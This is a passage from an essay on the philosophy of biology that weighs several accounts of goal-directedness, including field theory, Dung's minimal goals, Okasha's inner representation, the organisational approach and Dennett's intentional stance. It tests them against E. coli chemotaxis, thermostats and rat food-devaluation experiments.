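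The other goal state, the one people have in mind, is being where the chemical is most concentrated. If a cell at the peak swims off, its change in position would end *G*, and another part of the cell, its motors, soon reverses in response. The direction the cell is facing and the direction its motors are turning are also independent, because every combination can occur. But Nagel asked for changes that keep the system in *G* or return it there, and one reversal of the motors may do neither. The cell therefore passes only if a reliable tendency is enough. This is a fairer reading than requiring every correction to succeed, since a woodpecker that moves to another part of the trunk may not find a grub there either.

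Under Woodfield's core concept, *E. coli* is plainly not goal-directed, since nobody thinks it has desires and beliefs. His broader concept requires an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. The cell has something a little like a belief, because its methyl groups carry information about the recent past and affect what it does next. Anything like a desire for serine is harder to find. A thermostat has a dial that specifies 20°C, but no part of the bacterium specifies a concentration of serine to aim for. The cell pursues serine in particular because of the shape of its receptors, and these same receptors detect the serine.

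Bacteria do have one feature that resembles a desire. Hazelbauer mentions that some responses become much stronger after the cells have grown in particular conditions. Two bacteria with the same genes in the same gradient can then differ in how strongly they pursue a chemical, as two people offered the same food may differ in how much they want it. The resemblance is slight, though, and I would be surprised if Woodfield had accepted it.

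Someone who says that people project a builder's purpose onto a thermostat cannot say the same of *E. coli*, because nobody built it. They would have to say that people are either projecting something else onto the bacterium or treating a function as a goal.

### Neither automata nor thinkers

*Natural Agency* (2017), by Fermín Fulda, uses bacteria as a test case for agency. Fulda holds that an agent is a system that can respond to affordances, the opportunities and threats that its surroundings present. He argues that bacteria adapt their behaviour to circumstances too well to be mere machines, but that they lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. In his view, philosophers who assume that agency requires cognition create a false choice between dismissing bacteria as automata and crediting them with thought. On Fulda's account, agency comes in degrees, with single cells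 at one end and people at the other.

The claim that bacteria don't think is easy to accept, but the claim that they differ from machines needs more support. A guided missile also adapts its course, in some ways better than *E. coli* does. In his later paper, Fulda accepts that missiles and thermostats are purposive, but says that a designer gives a machine its goal, whereas an organism's goals come from the organism itself. This difference does not show in how the bacterium or the missile behaves, so we could not detect it from striving and plasticity alone.

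Adler's experiments also raise a question about affordances, because the cell swims toward sugars that it cannot use as food. Fulda could say that the cell is responding wrongly to an apparent opportunity, as a fish does when it takes a lure. This description is natural, but it assumes that the cell responds to food, whereas the experiments suggest that it responds to the chemical.

Tyler Burge reached a similar position by another route. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes a "primitive agency" that does not require an organism to represent anything, and he thinks it probably extends to single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia. His examples include swimming, eating and mating. As Pollon quotes him, action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, "issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities". Burge regards shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing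 in the headlights as behaviour but not action. He counts a muscle spasm as neither, because it belongs to a part of the animal and not to the whole.

Pollon objects that Burge never explains what these central capacities are in biological terms. They can't be capacities of a central nervous system, since a paramecium has none. Tying them to the cell nucleus would exclude bacteria such as *E. coli*, which have no nucleus, for a reason unrelated to their behaviour. The relevant capacity might instead be the supply of phosphate to CheY, which links the receptors to all the motors and so coordinates the whole cell. But if coordination of this kind is enough, sneezing is an action after all, because it also depends on a centre, in the brainstem, that coordinates many muscles.

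Pollon concludes that on the most straightforward biological readings, Burge's account makes all behaviour count as action, and that adjusting it to fit Burge's examples brings back the representations he wanted to avoid. Burge presents his description as a rough guide to the examples, not a definition, so he could answer that biologists will fill in the details. Pollon replies that an account compatible with anything they might find is trivial.

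The objection is a serious problem for Burge's distinction between action and mere behaviour. It is much less of a problem for the claim that *E. coli* has a goal, because that claim does not depend on the distinction. Burge does not count shivering as an action, but it helps keep the body at 37°C, so Nagel would still count it as part of a goal-directed process.

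## Whether the criteria are too wide

If striving and plasticity are enough for having a goal, then both a bacterium and a thermostat have goals. Some philosophers and biologists accept that result, and a few would go further. Others add a requirement that excludes the bacterium, the thermostat or both. Others think that whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is describing it.

### Accepting the breadth

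Babcock and McShea (2023) present the most permissive view, field theory, in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*. They define a field as a physical structure that is larger than the things inside it and influences them wherever they are. Their examples include a chemical gradient in a pond, the Earth's gravity and an advertising campaign. A goal-directed thing sits inside a field, and the field directs it. For instance, a homing torpedo that snags on kelp can get back on course because the noise of the target ship still reaches it. Babcock and McShea therefore treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

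They argue that a goal-directed thing rarely contains enough information to find its way alone. In water with no gradient, *E. coli* makes the same kinds of runs and tumbles but goes nowhere in particular. Someone who knew every molecule in the cell still couldn't predict which way it would drift without knowing where the serine was. The cell's methyl groups record the concentration from a few seconds ago, but that information came from the surrounding water.

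Field theory makes the class of goal-directed things very wide. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They deny that the rock is an agent to any significant degree, since an agent must have internal fields that direct its own parts. A bacterium has some internal structure of this kind. They embrace the implication that it has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is steering it there, even though it will eventually starve.

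They don't say whether a thermostat qualifies, but it seems to, because the air in the room surrounds the metal strip and determines how far it bends. The thermostat also shows the problem with locating the source of direction outside the system. Whether air at 19°C leads to heating depends on the dial, so the air can't be what makes 20°C the goal. Similarly, the same serine gradient attracts normal bacteria but has no effect on Armstrong's mutants.

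Babcock and McShea grant that the right internal mechanisms are necessary, and that their theory does not predict which things will be goal-directed. But then the field seems to supply information about where a goal lies, while something inside the system makes it a goal. Levin and Resnik (2026) raise a similar objection in *Mind Everywhere*. They think that fields help explain how an embryo develops, but that we also need to know how cells interpret them.

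Levin and Resnik accept that the criteria are wide, but for a different reason. They follow William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and they hold that its lowest forms require only persistence and plasticity. They therefore count a thermostat as an agent with very low intelligence. They aren't claiming that everything has a mind, since a piece of granite has no intelligence. They also list many further abilities that systems more intelligent than a thermostat may have, such as learning, planning and language.

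Levin and Resnik use the word "intelligence" because they think it helps biologists discover things. Barium makes the heads of planarian flatworms degenerate, but the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, by changing the activity of a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik think biologists will learn more about such cases by asking how the tissue solves a problem than by only tracing its chemistry. They also report that a 24-hour treatment can make an animal regrow a leg over a year and a half, which suggests that the experimenter does not have to direct each step.

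These are impressive results, but an assumption can lead to discoveries without being true. In 1824, Sadi Carnot assumed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which does not exist, and still worked out that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. Levin and Resnik could reply that the comparison misses their point, because they say that a system has a goal whenever tools designed for goal-directed systems, such as control theory, predict and control it well, which makes the tools' success part of what having a goal is. This view also weakens the case for calling a thermostat intelligent, because they concede that simple regulation may be best explained without agency or intelligence.

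### From minimal goals to goal-directed control

One could accept that bacteria have goals but deny that they have them in the way people do. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes a minimal form of goal-directedness from a higher one. In the minimal form, a system aims for certain states in many different situations and seeks to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung reads "aims" and "seeks" in an undemanding way, so that a system has a goal if attributing one helps us predict, understand or control it.

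All organisms, including bacteria, have goals in this sense. So do some AI systems, such as a chess program whose moves one can predict by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. Tables and pocket calculators have none. A thermostat probably has one, since it keeps a room at a particular temperature despite open windows.

Someone who types 17 × 23 into a calculator can predict that it will display 391 by assuming that it is trying to get the right answer, which is much easier than studying its circuits. So attributing a goal to the calculator seems useful. Dung excludes the calculator because it does not continuously seek out or maintain any state. That is a good reason, but it comes from the behavioural half of the definition, not from the usefulness of attributing a goal.

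The higher form is goal-directed control, in which a system represents the value of different outcomes and how its actions lead to them. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value. In habitual control, a system learns the value of an action without representing the outcome it leads to.

Suppose a rat can press a lever, which produces a food pellet 80 per cent of the time, or pull a chain, which produces sugar water half the time. If a pellet is worth 10 to the rat and a sip of sugar water is worth 6, the expected values are:

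*lever: 0.8 × 10 = 8*

*chain: 0.5 × 6 = 3*

The rat should press the lever. Now suppose it comes to dislike the pellets, so that each pellet is worth −5. The expected value of pressing falls to −4, and a rat with goal-directed control will switch to the chain straight away. A rat with a habit still has a value of 8 stored for pressing, so it will keep pressing until experience lowers that value.

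This distinction lets one say that bacteria have goals and that people have them in a more demanding way. But someone who thinks bacteria have no goals can accept the whole scale and still apply the word "goal" only at the upper end. Dung's best reason for starting lower is that his other dimensions of agency, such as planning and acting without prompting, require a system to have something to pursue. A robot that moved entirely at random might start moving without a prompt and knock things over, but it would not be acting independently in pursuit of anything.

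### The rat and the devalued food

Psychologists can test for goal-directed control. In a well-known experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not followed the food.

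The lever produced no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not have learned there that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. In later work, Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Before the pellets lost their value, an observer could not have told from the pressing alone which rats were acting from habit.

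Okasha describes two tests that Dickinson derived from this line of work:

1. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The rat that goes on pressing for food it no longer wants fails this test.
2. The action must be sensitive to the causal link between it and the outcome. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this.

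A thermostat arguably passes the first test. If somebody turns its dial down from 20°C to 15°C, it no longer heats the room at 19°C. But it fails the second. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C and an electrician connects the contact to a cooling unit instead of a heater. At 19°C the contact closes and the room gets colder, which keeps the contact closed, and the thermostat never adjusts to the reversed effect. *E. coli* would presumably fail the second test in the same way if a mutation reversed the effect of CheY on its motors, because it would swim away from serine for as long as it lived. It also seems to fail the first test, since it would keep swimming toward serine that contained an undetectable poison.

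Okasha thinks the second test is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out which actions cause which rewards. He prefers to say that an animal's behaviour is goal-directed, in the psychologists' sense, if it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without states like these. The piping plover, a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing and leads predators away from its chicks, may be an example. Carolyn Ristau found that the display is highly sensitive to where the intruder is and how it moves, and argued that the bird wants to lead the intruder away.

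But we can easily mistake behaviour with no known explanation for behaviour that has none. Experiments suggest that the hunting spider *Portia* follows a simple rule when it makes detours that look planned, and Okasha concludes from this that it isn't planning. That conclusion may be too quick. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported that spiders from *Portia*'s group could look at two walkways from a tower, climb down to where they could no longer see the prey, and still usually choose the walkway that led to it. We should be wary both of trusting clever-looking behaviour and of assuming that one simple rule explains everything an animal can do.

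Dickinson's two tests do not show that a bacterium lacks a goal in Nagel's sense, because psychologists use "goal-directed" more strictly than he did. A bacterium that fails both tests still strives and is still plastic.

### An inner state that represents the goal

Okasha's own proposal is less demanding than goal-directed control. He suggests that the processes philosophers have called goal-directed may all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. In the simplest version, the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and changes that state to match. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists attribute representations to parts of the brain that a person knows nothing about.

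The proposal has several advantages. A salmon can represent a stream that has dried up, so the missing stream is not a problem. Conscious human purposes are also representations, which explains why they belong with the other cases. The proposal also avoids Mayr's idea of a genetic program. Okasha considers that idea at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings and don't only issue instructions.

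Requiring that some part of the system specify its goal would narrow the criteria, but a thermostat would meet this requirement better than a bacterium. The thermostat meets it almost perfectly because its dial specifies a temperature, while nothing in the bacterium corresponds to the dial. Most people who want a stricter criterion would not expect it to favour the thermostat.

The device works just as well if somebody scrapes the numbers off the dial, because the dial's position still determines when the heater switches on. This is a problem for the objection that the dial represents 20°C only to the people who read it. To exclude the device, one needs an account of what makes an inner state represent something for the system itself, which Okasha admits is a difficult question. A popular answer among philosophers is that a state's function determines what it represents. Goals would then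 depend on functions, which reverses Nagel's view.

A tadpole's development raises the opposite problem, because including it would require saying that the tadpole's genes represent an adult frog. Some philosophers have defended that idea, but Okasha notes that it is more controversial than the idea that states of a nervous system represent the world. He concludes that his proposal might not pick out the cases that Nagel and Mayr had in mind.

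### Goals of a system's own

Another complaint about the thermostat is that 20°C makes no difference to *it*. If the room freezes, the owner suffers, not the device. The organisational approach tries to explain what it means for a system to have goals of its own. Cuciniello (2026) writes in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* that the approach's supporters draw on Immanuel Kant's idea that an organism is both cause and effect of itself.

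The organisational theory of goal-directedness distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the flow of blood. A constraint influences a process but stays much the same while doing so, as a blood vessel does when it channels the flow. In an organism the constraints depend on one another. The heart sends the lungs the blood that keeps their tissue alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart beating. A system has "closure" if each constraint in it depends on at least one other and at least one other depends on it. This activity keeps the organisation in existence, which is the organism's goal on the basic version of the theory.

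*E. coli* passes, because it makes its own membrane, receptors and flagella, which help it get the materials to make more of them. A thermostat fails, because its strip and heater do not build or repair each other. A marble in a bowl fails too, so the approach also deals with the equilibrium problem.

Tying goals to the maintenance of an organism's own organisation makes some cases hard to explain. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water, swims upstream to spawn, and then dies. The journey is a standard example of goal-directed behaviour, but it destroys the fish. A tadpole is also a problem, because it replaces much of its organisation as it becomes a frog. Cuciniello argues that the basic version of the account fits goals into a world of ordinary causes, but only by taking a narrow view of what the goals of organisms are. A later version treats an organism as regulating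 changes to its own organisation. She finds this version promising for development but doubts that it is still fully naturalistic.

A defender could more plausibly say that self-maintenance explains why an organism has goals of its own, without being its only goal. But then something else has to identify its particular goals. For example, *E. coli* swims toward sugars that it cannot use and that do nothing for its survival. The evidence that these sugars are its goal is that it swims toward them from many starting points.

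Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a similar but simpler test. A living thing, or a part of one, is a candidate for having goals if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being placed at random somewhere in its normal environment. If it could do this only when placed in the right part of a larger system, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

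By this test, free-living bacteria and most animals and plants are candidates. Many insect colonies are too, since beekeepers can move a whole hive. A human gene is not a candidate, because a cell copies it only if it is in the right place in the genome. A heart is not, because a surgeon would have to connect it. Bourrat and Barron leave artefacts aside, but a thermostat would fail, since it can neither repair itself nor reproduce.

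A worker honeybee is a harder case. A worker that loses her colony cannot start another and soon dies. Bourrat and Barron might say that the goal belongs to the colony, and attributing it to her mistakes a part for the whole. But a bee that flies round a hedge to reach a patch of clover is striving toward the clover herself, whether or not she could survive alone. The test seems to identify things that can live independently, which are not quite the same as things that pursue ends.

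Attributing goals to whole organisms also invites a more general criticism. In *Biological agency: A concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject the idea that an organism as a whole controls what happens in it. As Cuciniello reports their argument, particular parts are always in control, such as the neurons that govern a daily rhythm. They write that crediting "the whole system" "is not a well-formed causal statement". On this view, the supply of phosphate to CheY controls the motors of *E. coli*, and saying that the bacterium controls them adds nothing.

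This is a good reason not to treat an organism as an extra cause alongside its parts, but it is a weaker objection to saying that the organism has a goal. We can say that a relay team won a race without implying that the team did anything beyond what its runners did. Nagel likewise attributes the goal to the system because of how its parts are related. Cuciniello makes a similar reply for the organisational approach, on which the whole is just the network of relations between constraints. DiFrisco and Gawne concede that this approach may be defensible.

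### Goals and the people who attribute them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask whether an animal *really* has beliefs and desires. He distinguished several stances we can take toward a system. A chess player playing against a computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its chips (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or from what it would be sensible to do if it wanted to win (the intentional stance). Dennett held that the intentional stance is appropriate if it helps us predict and explain what the system does.

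Both the bacterium and the thermostat can qualify. Dennett argued that if we made a thermostat more and more elaborate, there would be no precise moment at which it began to have genuine beliefs. But if all that matters is whether attributing a goal is useful, goals seem to depend on how clever the observer is. A being that could calculate the movement of every molecule would not need to attribute a goal to *E. coli*. It would be odd if that being's presence changed whether the bacterium had a goal.

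Dung, following Dennett, replies that goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which someone can recognise by taking the intentional stance, so they do not exist only relative to an interpreter. The pattern would still be there even though the all-knowing calculator would miss it. This is a better view, and it makes usefulness a way of finding goals rather than what constitutes them. One then has to say what the pattern is. Dung describes a system that reaches and maintains certain states in many situations despite disturbances, which is very close to striving and plasticity.

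Bourrat and Barron avoid some of the confusion by separating the question of whether a system is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals. The heart fails their test for being a candidate, but it is still useful to say that it is for pumping blood, because a full mechanical explanation would fill a book. Biologists also find it useful to describe a gene as trying to make copies of itself. A thermostat would presumably belong with the heart and the gene. A cheetah hunting for food is a candidate, and a goal also helps to explain its behavior.

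The shorthand can mislead. Biologists once thought the role of worker honeybees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her. Levin and Dennett had accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of goal-directed language. Bourrat and Barron answer that "teleophilia", the habit of finding goals everywhere, does at least as much harm.

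Okasha suggests, more sceptically, that people may project goals onto nature. He notes that a tadpole's metamorphosis, the regrowth of a salamander's leg and a salmon's journey have very different explanations, and that understanding one tells us little about the others. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes have in common only that they remind us of somebody trying to do something. On this view, the bacterium and the thermostat may have nothing in common with a person who has a goal except that all three give us this impression.

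Okasha's observation that goal-directed processes are so varied does not show that we project goal-directedness onto them. Ivy climbs with small roots, peas with tendrils, and runner beans by twining their stems. These plants do not form a natural group in biology, but they climb regardless of how we describe them. A plant is a weed, however, only if somebody doesn't want it there. The variety Okasha describes is compatible with "goal-directed" being a word like "climbing" rather than "weed".

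People can also see goals in things that don't meet the criteria. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle, and nearly everyone described the shapes as characters chasing or fighting one another. But the shapes had no plasticity, because they would not have gone round an obstacle held in front of them. This supports Okasha's claim that people are prone to see goals, but it also shows that an experimenter can check whether they are right to see striving and plasticity in a particular case.

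Two 2025 papers on artificial intelligence argue that measurements of agency or goal-directedness depend on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues take up Dennett's puzzle of how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. They argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, because each property that agency requires depends on one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard examine attempts to identify goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

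The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Nagel's analysis depends on where one draws a system's boundary, and Lee and McShea's scores depend on which goal one specifies. A bacterium that scores 0.04 for persistence with the serine as the goal scores −0.04 with the opposite end of the channel as the goal. But once someone has chosen the goal, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, a passenger walking forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are objective. To show that goals are in the eye of the beholder, one would have to show that the facts support no choice of boundary or goal better than any other. Moving the serine and watching where the bacteria go gives us a reason to prefer one choice.

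### Disagreements about words and about abilities

The table shows what the main responses imply. Some verdicts on the thermostat are inferences, because several of these authors do not discuss it.

| Response | *E. coli* in a gradient | A thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Field theory | Has a goal, which an external field directs it toward | Probably has a goal |
| Levin and Resnik | Has a goal and some intelligence | Has a goal and very little intelligence |
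| Dung's minimal goal-directedness | Has a goal | Probably has a goal |
| Goal-directed control | Does not have it | Does not have it |
| Okasha's inner representation | Doubtful | Has a goal, if the dial represents a temperature |
| The organisational approach | Has goals of its own | Has no goals of its own |
| Bourrat and Barron | A candidate for having goals | Not a candidate, though talk of its goal may be useful |
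| Dennett's intentional stance | Has a goal if attributing one is useful | Has a goal if attributing one is useful |
| Projection | People see it as having a goal | People see it as having a goal |

The verdicts in the table differ a great deal, but the people who hold them could all agree on what the thermostat will do if someone opens a window, turns the dial or replaces the heater with a cooler. This suggests sorting the disagreements by whether any experiment could settle them between people who already agree on how a system works.

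Much of the dispute over the thermostat is about the word "goal", and so is the disagreement over a bacterium in water without a gradient. Babcock and McShea say this bacterium has more agency than one swimming up a gradient toward food. They expect supporters of the organisational approach to deny that it is acting as an agent at all, because its swimming contributes nothing to its survival. Both sides expect the same behaviour from it, which is to run and tumble with no overall direction.

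Other disagreements are about abilities, such as whether the spider *Portia* plans its route before it sets off, or whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food. These are questions about what happens inside the animal, and better experiments can answer them without anyone deciding whether "goal-directed" should also apply to bacteria.

Disagreements about words still matter, because people draw conclusions from the words. Someone who hears that *E. coli* has a goal might expect it to stop approaching a chemical that has started to harm it, as the rats did with the pellets. That guess would be reasonable if "goal" were used as psychologists use it, but it does not follow from striving and plasticity, so it helps to say which ability one means.

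Levin and Resnik's dispute with critics such as DiFrisco and Gawne is partly about whether cells that rebuild a flatworm's head deserve the word "intelligent", which depends on how one uses the word. It is also about the factual question of whether biologists who think of cells that way will find treatments that others would miss, although Levin and Resnik acknowledge that it can take decades to tell how fruitful an approach has been.
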